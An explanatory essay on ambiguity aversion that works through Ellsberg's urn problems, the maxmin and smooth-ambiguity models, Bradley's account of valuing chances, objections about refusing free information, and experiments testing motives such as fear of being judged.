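# Ambiguity aversion as an end or as a means: how to tell which

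## The preference for known odds and the ways to explain it

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds, strong enough that a person will give something up for it. Decision theorists use *ambiguity* to mean uncertainty in which the probabilities of the outcomes are not known. A fair coin toss is uncertain but unambiguous, while the success of a barely tested medical treatment is ambiguous. Economists have used ambiguity aversion to explain why many people own no shares, how much insurance people buy and which treatments patients choose, as Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) recount in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*.

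The economist Frank Knight separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty" in 1921. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 then developed a theory on which the distinction seemed to make no difference to choice. On this theory, bets reveal beliefs, so someone who would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow treats rain as more likely. If all her bets are consistent in certain ways, an observer can work out numerical probabilities for her and describe her as maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* described two simple problems in which many thoughtful people make choices that no such probabilities can fit.

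### Ellsberg's two problems

Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The known urn holds 50 of each colour. The unknown urn could hold any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A bet on a colour pays $100 if a ball drawn from the chosen urn is that colour, and nothing otherwise.

Most people do not care which colour they bet on within either urn. Ellsberg found, by asking people informally rather than running an experiment, that a majority preferred the known urn to the unknown one when betting on red, and also when betting on black. Let *r* be the probability that such a person gives to red in the unknown urn. The preference about red requires *r* to be less than ½. The preference about black requires 1 − *r* to be less than ½, so *r* must also be more than ½, which is a contradiction. The size of the prize makes no difference, since all the bets have the same two payoffs and a person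 who wants the $100 will take the bet with the higher chance of winning it.

The three-colour problem needs only one urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | exactly ⅓ |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to ⅔ |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | ⅓ to 1 |
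| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | exactly ⅔ |

People commonly prefer "red" to "black", and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) points out that the favoured bet in each pair has an exact chance of winning, while the other has a range of possible chances centred on the same figure. Let *R*, *B* and *Y* be the probabilities of the colours. Preferring "red" requires *R* > *B*. Preferring "black or yellow" requires *B* + *Y* > *R* + *Y*, and subtracting *Y* from both sides gives *B* > *R*.

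These choices also break Savage's sure-thing principle. If two actions have the same payoff in some event, the principle requires that the choice between them not depend on that payoff. If a person would not prefer the second action knowing the event would not happen, and would have no reason to prefer it knowing the event would happen, she should not prefer it when she doesn't know which is true. Yellow is such an event, because "red" and "black" both pay nothing on yellow, while "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" both pay $100. Without the yellow column of the table, the two pairs of bets are identical, so anyone who prefers "red" to "black" should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

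Showing the conflict in the two-urn problem takes a few more steps. Ellsberg marks each ball with the number of its urn and puts all 200 balls into a single urn. A person might prefer to bet on "known red", a red ball from the known urn, rather than on "unknown red".

1. Add a $100 payoff on "known black" to both bets. By the sure-thing principle she must prefer "known red or known black" to "unknown red or known black".
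2. "Known red or known black" covers exactly 100 of the 200 balls, and so does "unknown red or unknown black". If she is indifferent between these two, she must prefer "unknown red or unknown black" to "unknown red or known black".
3. Both of those bets pay on "unknown red". Take that payoff away from each, and she must prefer "unknown black" to "known black".

The typical chooser prefers "known black", so she has to give up either Savage's sure-thing principle or his assumption that her preferences form one consistent ranking.

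### Four explanations of the same choices

The choices do not settle why a person makes them, and at least four accounts are open.

A person who prefers known odds may have a terminal preference for them, meaning that she wants them for their own sake and would still want them if they served no other purpose. Similarly, a woman who walks home along the river because she likes the river will still walk there on a day when the road is quicker.

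A person's preference for known odds may be instrumental, meaning that she wants them as a means to some end. An instrumental preference disappears when the end is removed or secured in another way. For example, a man who carries an umbrella to stay dry leaves it behind if his whole route is under cover.

She may follow a cautious decision rule. A decision rule is a way of ranking options given one's ends and beliefs, and is neither an end nor a means. For example, a traveller who wants only to catch his plane may rank departure times by their worst case, and so leave early enough to allow for the worst traffic of the year. Similarly, someone who wants only the $100 but ranks bets by the lowest chance of winning that the facts allow will rank the known urn (50 in 100) above the unknown urn (0 in 100). Ellsberg's own explanation is a milder rule, which gives some weight to the best estimate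 of the chance of winning and some to the lowest reasonable estimate.

Or she may be making a mistake, meaning a choice she would withdraw once she understood the problem. For example, a shopper takes the larger packet because he thinks it is cheaper by weight, then reads the label and puts it back. Ellsberg used "mistake" in this sense for people who want to change their choice when they see that it conflicts with Savage's axioms, though he thought such people were the exception.

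The instrumental account is really a family of accounts, since known odds might serve several ends.

The simplest end the preference could serve is winning more often. If the chooser has no reason to think red more likely than black in the unknown urn, her average chance of winning a single draw is 50 in 100 with either urn, so this end gives her no reason to prefer one over the other. Someone who thinks the chances differ is either suspicious of the unknown urn or confused about the arithmetic.

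Another possible end is a guaranteed minimum chance of winning. In the three-colour urn, a bet on red guarantees a one-in-three chance, while the chance for a bet on black could be as low as zero. This end differs only slightly from the worst-case rule. A person with the end wants the minimum chance itself, perhaps because she has promised someone a real chance, whereas a person with the rule wants only the prize and uses the minimum chance to rank the bets.

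Known odds also protect against a cheating opponent. Ellsberg imagines a subject who wonders whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and how. Ordinary rigging would not explain the pattern, because an urn with fewer red balls has more black ones and should attract bets on black. For suspicion to explain it, the chooser must fear an opponent who can adjust the mix to the bet or decide which bet to offer once the mix is set.

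Another possible reason to prefer the known urn is to avoid being judged. Someone who loses on the unknown urn may look as if she bet on something she knew nothing about, whereas a loss on the known urn is bad luck. The expectation that others will judge one's choice is called *other-evaluation*.

A similar explanation is that the chooser wants to avoid regret, in which case she is her own judge. Ellsberg notes that a person who considers only how much more the other bet would have paid, given the ball drawn, would not show the usual pattern, because the two pairs of bets in the three-colour problem are the same on that measure. The prospect of learning afterwards that the urn held hardly any balls of the colour she bet on might produce it.

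Finally, choosing the known urn saves effort. Its odds are on the label, so a person who takes it can stop thinking about how somebody might have filled the other one.

### Removing an end

An instrumental preference is a means to an end, so one can test for it by removing the suspected end, or securing it in some other way, and checking whether the preference for known odds remains. If the preference disappears, it was a means to that end. If it only shrinks, the end accounted for part of it.

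A footnote in Ellsberg's paper, which refers to experiments by Howard Raiffa, gives an example of securing an end in another way. The chooser tosses a coin to pick her own colour for the unknown urn. Her chance of winning is then half of *r* plus half of 1 − *r*, which is ½ whatever the mix. That chance is guaranteed, even if an opponent filled the urn beforehand. If she understands the coin toss and still insists on the known urn, she is not doing so to guarantee a minimum chance or to protect herself from a cheat.

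Kocher and colleagues took a simpler precaution by having each participant choose a personal winning colour before hearing anything about the bets, so that nobody could have stacked the bag against them. Some participants still avoided the unknown bag, and fear of a stacked bag is a poor explanation of their choices. Judgement, regret and effort remain possible explanations.

The general weakness of the test is that a preference that outlasts the removal of one end, or of every end on a list, may still serve an end that nobody has listed. Two ends may also each be enough to sustain the preference. If a woman avoids the unknown urn both to escape blame and to escape regret, making her choice private will not change her behaviour, and neither will promising never to reveal the mix, but doing both will. And a person who follows a cautious rule will keep following it when every further end is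 gone, since the rule was never a means to any of them. A lasting preference therefore narrows the possible explanations, but how much depends on how complete the list was and whether the experimenter removed the ends together.

### Aversion, indifference and the price of known odds

The test presupposes a preference to explain, but the usual experiment is a poor way to detect one. It offers a single choice between a 50:50 urn and an unknown urn. A person who finds the two equally good must still pick one, and if she breaks the tie in favour of the simpler or more familiar urn, she gives the same answer as someone who strongly dislikes ambiguity. Her choices do not conflict with Savage's theory, because the contradictions above arise only if the preference is strict.

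Making the known urn slightly worse can distinguish a preference for known odds from tie-breaking. People who bet on red from the known urn only to break a tie should switch to the other urn when the known one holds 49 red balls and 51 black. Ellsberg reports that many people still prefer to bet on red from the known urn.

Two measures extend this idea by recording how much a person will give up. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money she finds exactly as good as a bet. If she values the bet on the known urn at $40 and the bet on the unknown urn at $34, knowing the odds is worth $6 to her. But this difference also depends on how she feels about risk and money. A very cautious person might value the same bets at $12 and $10, and the smaller difference wouldn't by itself show that she minds ambiguity less.

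An agent's matching probability is the known chance of winning that it finds exactly as good as an ambiguous bet for the same prize. Suppose that an agent is indifferent between betting on an unknown urn and betting on an urn with 42 winning balls in 100. Its matching probability is 0.42, which means that it gives up 8 percentage points of chance, from 50 to 42, to know the odds. Both bets pay $100 or nothing, so attitudes to money and to ordinary risk cancel out. A matching probability of 0.50 means that the agent is indifferent to ambiguity, and a higher one means that it is drawn to the ambiguous bet. The measure does not identify the reason for the 8-point gap, which could be that the agent values known odds for their own sake, wants protection from a cheat, or is confused.

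Researchers find the figure with a list of choices. For the even-chance bet, Kocher and colleagues offered the unknown bag against nine known bags, whose chances of winning rose from 25% to 65% in steps of five points. A person's score was the midpoint between the two chances where they switched to the known bag. The 42-ball agent would switch between 40% and 45% and score 0.425. An indifferent person may switch just before or just after 50%, so the researchers classed scores of 0.475 and 0.525 as neutral. They acknowledge that this class also includes people with a slight aversion.

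### How common the aversion is

Each of the experiment's 501 participants faced only one kind of bet. The table gives the results for the four kinds that involved only gains or only losses. The last column leaves out the people classed as neutral.

| Bet | Chose the unknown bag | Classed as neutral | Chose the unknown bag, among the non-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance to win €20 | 38.9% | 62.9% | 15.4% of 26 people |
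| 10% chance to win €20 | 57.7% | 70.2% | 71.4% of 21 people |
| 50% chance to lose €20 | 47.9% | 77.5% | 64.7% of 17 people |
| 10% chance to lose €20 | 63.0% | 66.7% | 28.0% of 25 people |

The top row is Ellsberg's case, where the familiar aversion appeared but was small. The median matching probability was 0.48, and most people were at or near indifference. Among the rest, avoidance of the unknown bag was strong, with a median of 0.43. In the other rows, the attitude reversed for some bets. Non-neutral people leaned towards the unknown bag for an unlikely gain and for an even chance of a loss, and away from it for an unlikely loss, though these groups are very small.

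The bottom row also shows how much tie-breaking can distort the results. On the direct choice alone, people facing an unlikely loss seem to like ambiguity, 63% to 37%, but the non-neutral among them disliked it. Subtracting the non-neutral people leaves 48, nearly all of them classed as neutral, and the majority came from the 39 of these who had picked the unknown bag. In Ellsberg's case the same subtraction gives 24 out of 46, about an even split, so the ties happened to cancel out there, but that isn't guaranteed. Kocher and colleagues put their conclusion in their title, and softened it for the journal version, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*.

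Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, reached a similar view using the three-colour problem. They varied the proportion of red until a person was indifferent between "red" and "black", then did the same for the other pair of bets. Someone who treats the two unknown colours as equally likely will be indifferent at one third red both times. Someone averse to ambiguity will be indifferent at less than a third in the first comparison and at more than a third in the second, where the unambiguous bet loses on red. The equal-likelihood account predicted behaviour better than its rivals, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect. Asking both questions mattered a great deal, because in one version of the experiment 73% of the observations looked averse on the first comparison and 48% on the second.

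*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed a richer set of choices, in which 154 people repeatedly divided money among three assets. One asset paid out with a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. A person could avoid the ambiguity by holding equal amounts of those two. On average the choices fitted a mild aversion to ambiguity, but most participants fell into two groups of nearly equal size. A model that treats all three outcomes as equally likely better fitted the choices of 44.8% of participants, and a model that allows extra weight on the worse of the two ambiguous outcomes better fitted those of 42.9%.

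L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, but much weaker aversion for losses. The aversion also varies with the setting. Binmore and colleagues, summarising earlier experiments, report that it is stronger when the known chance of winning is moderate or high, and when people see the ambiguous bet next to an unambiguous one. Ellsberg observed that it weakens somewhat after people have seen as few as two or four balls from the unknown urn.

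These patterns bear on the choice between the four explanations. If most of a group is close to indifferent, an experiment that removes a motive for preferring known odds may find no effect only because few people had the preference to begin with. The reversals count against the view that people in general want known odds for their own sake, since that preference should also appear for losses and long shots unless something else outweighs it there. They do not count decisively, because each participant in the experiment by Kocher and colleagues saw only one kind of bet. The people who avoided the unknown bag in one row of the table are therefore not the people who sought it out in another, and every row could include a minority with a steady terminal preference.

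## What the theories say is being valued

Economists have proposed about a dozen formal theories of choice under ambiguity, which Machina and Siniscalchi survey. Each theory gives a formula for ranking bets, but a formula can match a person's choices exactly without explaining why she makes them. Neither of the two most widely used theories explains this.

### Ranking by the worst case

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, replaced Savage's single probability for each event with a set of probabilities. Let *f* be a bet, *s* a possible state of the world (such as "the ball is red") and *u*(*f*(*s*)) the utility of what the bet pays in that state. Let *C* be the set of probability distributions that the person takes seriously. The value of the bet is

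V(*f*) = the minimum, over all *P* in *C*, of Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)).

For each bet, she works out the expected utility under every distribution in the set and keeps the lowest figure. She then picks the bet whose lowest figure is highest.

In the two-urn problem, let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, so expected utility equals the chance of winning. Suppose she takes seriously any mix of the unknown urn from 40 to 60 red balls. A bet on either colour from the known urn is worth 0.50 to her. From the unknown urn, a bet on red is worth 0.40, its value with 40 red balls, and a bet on black is also worth 0.40, its value with 60 red balls. She therefore prefers the known urn for both colours, and her matching probability is 0.40. These preferences don't contradict each other, because she evaluates the two colours with different distributions.

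Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from conditions on choice, two of which set it apart from ordinary expected utility. The first, uncertainty aversion, requires that if two bets are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Tossing a coin to pick the colour is such a mixture, and its guaranteed chance of 0.50 is better than 0.40. The second, certainty-independence, requires that her ranking of two bets stay the same when she mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure outcome. Expected utility theory requires this for mixing with any third bet, but an uncertain third bet, unlike a sure outcome, can offset the bad cases of one bet and not the other.

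Utility in this formula attaches only to prizes, so the person doesn't seem to want known odds as an end. She might be following a decision rule, and a later paper supports this. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* counts a choice of *f* over *g* as "objectively rational" if *f* has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set. The choice is "subjectively rational" if the lowest expected utility of *f* is at least as high as the lowest for *g*. A bet on the known urn is better than a bet on red from the unknown urn if the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls, and worse if it has more. The objective standard therefore doesn't rank the two bets, and comparing the minimums is a way to choose when beliefs alone don't determine which is better.

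The maxmin rule would also fit someone who wants a guaranteed minimum chance of the prize, at least in a single choice. But that want can be satisfied. Suppose an experimenter gives her a separate ticket with a known 50% chance of $100. If all she wanted was one decent chance of the prize, she should no longer mind which urn her next bet uses. Someone following the maxmin rule would still rank that bet by its worst case.

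### Averaging over the possible odds

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a formula in which every possible distribution counts, and not just the worst:

V(*f*) = Σ μ(π) φ( Σ π(*s*) *u*(*f*(*s*)) ).

Here π is a possible distribution and μ(π) is how probable the person thinks it is. The inner sum is the bet's expected utility if π is correct, and φ is an increasing function that she applies to this figure before averaging. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly, bad possibilities lower the average more than equally distant good ones raise it. Aygün, Laeven and Stadje (2025) note in *Higher-Order Ambiguity Attitudes* that ambiguity aversion in this model means having a concave φ.

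Suppose she thinks that the unknown urn holds either 10 or 90 red balls, with equal probability, and that φ is the square root. A bet on the known urn is worth √0.5, or 0.707. A bet on either colour from the unknown urn is worth ½√0.1 + ½√0.9, or 0.632. A known chance of 0.40 is also worth √0.40, or 0.632, so her matching probability is again 0.40.

Klibanoff and colleagues say a key feature of their model is that it separates belief from attitude. The spread of μ describes how ambiguous she finds the urn, and the curve of φ describes how averse she is to that ambiguity. They also show that maxmin is a limiting case in which ambiguity aversion is infinite. Suppose φ(*x*) is −e^(−α*x*), which curves more sharply as α grows. With the same beliefs about the urn, her matching probability is 0.42 when α is 1, 0.17 when α is 10 and 0.11 when α is 100, approaching the worst case of 0.10 as α increases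 further.

Short of that limit, a desire to guarantee a minimum does not explain the aversion well. The square-root chooser would turn down a known urn with 30 winning balls for the unknown urn, which she values as much as a known urn with 40, even though the unknown urn might hold only 10. A maxmin chooser who considered every mix from 10 to 90 would take the known urn with 30.

That leaves two readings of φ, as a rule for averaging cautiously over hypotheses or as a measure of how much she values different chances of winning. The second reading makes most sense if the chances are facts about the world. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study a version of the smooth model in which the person believes that data could reveal the true distribution. An urn meets this condition because someone who keeps drawing from it, returning the ball each time, will eventually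 learn the mix. The urn therefore offers an actual chance of 0.1 or 0.9, even if the chooser doesn't know which, and she could care about the chance she has.

### Chances as things of value

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2016), the philosopher Richard Bradley proposed that people may value chances of good things as well as the things themselves. Chances could then have diminishing returns, as money does. For example, an extra ten percentage points' chance of a transplant would matter more to a patient who had no chance than to one who already had an 80% chance.

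Suppose she values a chance *c* of winning the $100 at √*c*. Going from no chance to a quarter then adds 0.50, while going from three quarters to certainty adds only 0.13. An urn known to hold half winning balls is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. If the unknown urn is equally likely to hold all winning balls, worth 1, or all losing balls, worth 0, its average value is 0.50. She therefore prefers the known urn, and would swap the unknown one for a known urn with just 25 winning balls in 100, which is also worth 0.50.

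The arithmetic is the same as in the smooth model with a square root for φ, but on Bradley's account the square root describes what is good for her. She maximises expected value in the ordinary way, and her chances are among the things that have value.

The account also removes the conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle. In the three-colour problem, the principle requires her to ignore yellow when she compares bets on red and on black. If chances have value, the two bets differ even when the ball is yellow. Someone who bet on red had a one-in-three chance of winning, while someone who bet on black may have had no chance. The two losers end up with the same money but different outcomes, and the principle applies only where the outcomes are the same.

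Fair lotteries give some reason to doubt the objection that a chance is worth nothing once the draw is over because the loser can't use it. If two patients need one kidney and a doctor tosses a coin, the loser has received something of value, a chance of getting it, which he would not have had if the doctor had given the kidney to the other patient. It is less clear whether people feel the same about a chance to win $100 by drawing from an urn.

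### Chances of winning and knowledge of the odds

Someone who values chances in this way has a terminal preference for chances of winning, not for knowing the odds. Another person might dislike not knowing the odds in itself, as some people hate not knowing where they are even when they are in no hurry. Suppose she values a bet at its average chance of winning, minus 0.10 if she doesn't know the odds. She then values the unknown urn, with its average chance of 0.50, at 0.40.

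These two people choose differently when an unknown urn is sure to be better, as when the known urn holds 50 winning balls and the unknown one holds 52 to 56.

- The person who values a chance at √*c* takes the unknown urn. At worst it is worth √0.52, or 0.72, against 0.71 for the known urn. The square root isn't essential here. If value rises with the chance, the better urn has a higher value under every possible mix, and so a higher average.
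- The person with the penalty averages the unknown urn at 0.54, subtracts 0.10 and gets 0.44. She takes the known urn, and accepts a chance of winning that she knows is lower.

She will take the unknown urn if it is better by enough. If it held between 70 and 90 winning balls, she would value it at 0.70 and take it. But however small the penalty, she will turn down an improvement that is smaller still. A maxmin chooser never strictly prefers the surely worse urn, because a bet that does better under every distribution also has a higher minimum. Bets of this kind can therefore help identify a dislike of unknown odds, which is why experimenters have offered people dominated options.

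A third urn separates the two people in the opposite direction. A fair coin toss decides whether it holds only winning balls or only losing ones, and everyone knows this. The overall chance of winning is one half, so a person who dislikes unknown odds has no reason to avoid it. But someone who values the chance of winning at the moment she draws will value this urn at only 0.50 and avoid it just as she avoids the unknown one.

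### One set of choices, several explanations

Suppose that an experimenter measures a woman's matching probability as 0.40 for red and 0.40 for black. At least five accounts fit.

| Account | What she believes about the unknown urn | What she values | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Any mix from 40 to 60 red is possible | The prize | Lowest chance = 0.40 |
| Strongly diminishing value of chances | 10 or 90 red, equally likely | A chance *c*, at *c*^0.5 | 0.632, the value of a known 0.40 |
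| Weakly diminishing value of chances | 0 or 100 red, equally likely | A chance *c*, at *c*^0.756 | 0.50, the value of a known 0.40 |
| Dislike of losing at unknown odds | Either colour is equally likely | A win at 1, an ordinary loss at 0, a loss at unknown odds at −0.2 | ½ − ½ × 0.2 = 0.40 |
| Suspicion | Somebody will cut the share of her colour to 40% | The prize | 0.40 |

Economists call this an identification problem, because the data fit more than one combination of beliefs and values. The experimenter can reduce the problem by also offering bets on the mix itself, such as a prize if the urn turns out to hold more than 80 red balls. Someone who believes the urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls will pay nothing for this bet, while someone who thinks 10 and 90 are equally likely will treat it as a coin toss. But even when these bets reveal a person's beliefs, the curve that fits the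 rest of her choices could represent either a value she places on chances or a rule she uses to average over them.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that, given their conditions, a person's choices determine the set *C* uniquely. This result holds only within their theory, and even there *C* need not be what she believes. She might think that any mix from 0 to 100 is possible, but set aside the more extreme ones and choose as though the range ran from 40 to 60. Nehring (2016) makes the point about representation theorems in general, which show that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions can be described by a certain formula. In Nehring's view, such a theorem redescribes behaviour compactly but does not explain it, and no formal inference from behaviour alone can reveal the psychology behind it.

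Aygün and colleagues define ambiguity aversion without relying on any one formula. Suppose a person has no reason to treat two states, such as red and black, differently, and stands to get 10 units of utility on red and 50 on black. She is ambiguity averse if she would rather move 10 units from the better state to the worse, for payoffs of 20 and 40, than move 10 units the other way, for payoffs of 0 and 60. Every maxmin chooser and every smooth chooser with a concave φ satisfies this definition, so observing the behaviour doesn't favour either theory. Aygün and colleagues also define a finer attitude, ambiguity prudence, using choices over three states. Those choices give more information about the shape of φ, but don't explain why she has a φ of that shape.

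### How far one can redescribe an outcome

The fourth row of the table splits "losing" into "losing at known odds" and "losing at unknown odds" and gives the two different values. If outcomes are split finely enough, any pattern of choice can be described as the pursuit of some end.

Nate Soares's blog post *Knightian uncertainty: a rejection of the MMEU rule* describes two imaginary agents who maximise expected utility, yet choose exactly as if they followed the maxmin rule, also called MMEU (maximising minimum expected utility). Paranoid Perry believes that nature will settle every ambiguity against him, as if it filled the urn after he had placed his bet. Cautious Caul has no such belief, but cares only about what happens in the least convenient of the possible worlds. The same choices can thus come from the rule, from Perry's strange belief or from Caul's strange value.

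If outcomes could be redescribed without limit, it would be meaningless to ask whether a preference is terminal. A man who picks an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple looks inconsistent, but one could always reply that he values "an apple when the alternative was a banana" differently from "an apple when the alternative was a cherry". In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed a limit: two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. By this standard, losing at unknown odds is a different outcome from losing at known odds if it is rational to mind the first more. Whether that is rational is the point in dispute, so Broome's principle clarifies what the argument is about but does not settle it.

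Anyone who adds a value for an outcome like "losing at unknown odds" to Savage's theory also loses part of the method for measuring that value. In Savage's theory, an observer works out how much a person values an outcome by pairing it with all sorts of events, including one that is certain to happen. But nobody can attach "losing at unknown odds" to a bet on the known urn, or offer it as a sure thing. Bradley avoids this difficulty by using the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which value attaches to propositions, which can include propositions about chances.

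The most useful limit for an observer who wants to know what a particular person values is that the proposed value should show up in her other choices. Suppose she has already bet on the unknown urn, and the experimenter offers to tell her the mix before the draw for a small fee. Knowing the mix can't change her bet or her chance of winning. She has a reason to pay if she dislikes losing at unknown odds, but not if she follows a worst-case rule or values chances themselves. Curiosity could also make her pay, so the observer would need to compare her with equally curious people who had no preference between the urns. If those who avoid unknown urns pay no more than the others, "losing at unknown odds" only relabels the choices it was meant to explain.

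### Free information and changed plans

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that treating Ellsberg's choices as rational is a mistake. They pointed out that people who choose as these theories describe will sometimes refuse free information or abandon their own plans.

An example is a game with the three-colour urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. The experimenter draws a ball. If it is yellow, the player gets $100 whatever she does. If it isn't, she gets $100 for naming its colour correctly. She can name a colour right away or wait until the experimenter tells her whether the ball is yellow.

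If she names black now, she wins on black or yellow, a chance of exactly two thirds. If she names red now, she wins on red or yellow, a chance that could be as low as one third. By the maxmin rule, she should name black.

Suppose instead that she waits and hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn holds *b* black balls, the chance of red is now 30/(30 + *b*), which ranges from one third to one. The chance of black is *b*/(30 + *b*), which ranges from zero to two thirds. The lowest chances are one third for red and zero for black, so she names red and drops the plan she would have made before hearing this.

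If she foresees this, she knows that waiting means choosing red, with a guaranteed chance of only one third, while naming black now guarantees a chance of two thirds. She will therefore refuse to wait, and would even pay not to hear the news. An ordinary expected utility maximiser never has a reason to turn down free information that she could ignore.

The smooth model gives the same result for some beliefs. Suppose the player thinks that the urn has 0 or 60 black balls with equal probability, uses a square root for φ, and updates her beliefs in the standard way. In advance, she values black at 0.82 and red at 0.79. After learning that the ball isn't yellow, she values black at 0.61 and red at 0.68.

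Changing her plan can also lower her chance of winning. Suppose the maxmin chooser who considers mixes from 40 to 60 red tosses a coin to pick her colour for the unknown urn. If the coin picks red, she holds a bet on red, which she values at 0.40, so she would accept a known urn with 45 winning balls in exchange. The coin toss gave her a 0.50 chance of winning under every mix, and the exchange lowers it to 0.45.

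Defenders of ambiguity aversion have three main ways out.

One approach, which Marciano Siniscalchi defended in a published reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, is to treat the player as someone who foresees her own later choices. She refuses the news because it comes with a decision that she expects to make badly by her present standards. If she could hear it and still bind herself to black, it would do her no harm. On this view she values commitment, like a man who leaves his credit card at home. But the man regards his later spending as weakness, whereas the player uses the same rule at both times and has no obvious reason to side with her earlier self.

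She could instead stick to her plan. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007) sets out ways to revise the set of distributions so that her original plan remains best. For example, once she hears that the ball isn't yellow, she might keep only the mixes with at least 30 black balls. The lowest chance is then one half for black and one third for red, so she still names black. But her choice now depends on a prize she can no longer get. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have planned to name red, and she would have to stick to red after hearing the same news, even though the remaining prizes would be the same. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to letting sunk costs affect a decision.

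The remaining way out is to restrict the beliefs. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), described sets of distributions with which a maxmin chooser never reverses her plans, provided she knows in advance what she will learn and when. Getting such a set in the game requires combining every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of red given that the ball isn't yellow. The enlarged set includes a distribution on which the ball is certain to be red, although she knows that only 30 of the 90 balls are. Her guaranteed chance of winning if she names black in advance therefore falls from two thirds to zero, and she names red both times. Her plans are now consistent, but she no longer has the preference for "black or yellow" that Ellsberg described.

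The force of the objection depends on why she prefers known odds. If she follows the maxmin rule only because she wants the $100, losing five percentage points of her chance of winning under every mix is a good reason to give up the rule or change how she applies it. If she wants known odds for their own sake, the lower chance may simply be what she gives up to have them, as a traveller gives up time to take a scenic route. Al-Najjar and Weinstein favour a third account, on which Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. People learn to be wary where someone else can manipulate the odds, and they carry the habit over to an urn nobody has tampered with. If so, many people should abandon the preference once they see what they lose by it.

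### Whether a rational agent could rank by the worst case

Soares argues that the maxmin rule is unfit as a general rule for an ideal agent, and that it doesn't even provide the caution that makes it attractive. In his "Game of Drawers", a player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. Drawer B pays $2 in the worse box and $10 in the better one. In the worse box, drawer A has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning a prize large enough (over $99,200) to bring its average payoff above $2. Soares expects most people to open drawer B, but a player who follows the maxmin rule assumes the worse box, compares the average payoffs there and opens drawer A.

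The rule therefore protects against unknown odds but not against bad results, so it is a poor choice for someone who adopts it as a means to safety. Soares adds that the rule requires a line between uncertainty one treats as hostile and uncertainty one gambles on in the usual way, and he sees no principled place to draw it.

He also imagines a tennis match that has already finished. A trusted friend gives the agent a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won. The agent hasn't yet worked out whether it is true, so he thinks his probability that she won should be either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. A bookmaker offers him odds of a billion to one on whichever player he chooses. Under the rule he refuses, because in the worst case for either bet he is certain to lose. The example is less damaging if he can choose the player by tossing a coin, because he then has an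 even chance of winning whoever won the match, and the rule requires him to accept. But once the coin has picked Anabel, under the rule he must cancel the bet if he can, which is the change of plan that Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to.

Soares thinks that utilities should account for caution. He would turn down a gamble that offers slightly more money on average but loses him $898 on one face of a thousand-sided die, because losing $898 hurts him more than the small extra gains help. If the same numbers were utilities instead of dollars, he would accept, because they would already reflect how much the loss hurts. He is willing to assume the worst if an adversary really controls the odds, as would be an expected utility maximiser who believed in the adversary.

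This is a good account of caution about money, but it can't by itself explain Ellsberg's choices, because all the bets have the same two payoffs. Soares must therefore attribute the preference to a belief, such as suspicion of whoever filled the urn, to an error, or to a dislike of not knowing the odds for its own sake. An agent with that dislike could still maximise expected utility, and would have a terminal preference for known odds.

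## Experiments that remove one suspected motive at a time

Experimenters have removed several of the purposes that known odds might serve, one at a time, to see whether people still choose the urn with known odds.

### Being judged by others

Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986), in *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, took five explanations from earlier writers and added a sixth, that people may not be avoiding ambiguity deliberately. The explanations included self-evaluation, other-evaluation and "hostile nature", the belief that an unknown urn will be stacked against whoever bets on it (Peer Community In, *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance*, 2022). In five experiments with bets for money, only other-evaluation changed what people chose.

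One account of ambiguity aversion is that people pick the bet they could most easily defend to others. In one experiment by Curley and colleagues, the aversion grew when more people watched the choice.

That result shows that an audience adds to the aversion, but not how much aversion would remain without one. The failure of the other explanations is weaker evidence, because the experimenter may not have changed the motive in question. Telling people that nobody has rigged an urn does not remove their suspicion if they don't believe it. A 2022 replication that included questions about such reasons did find support for hostility and regret.

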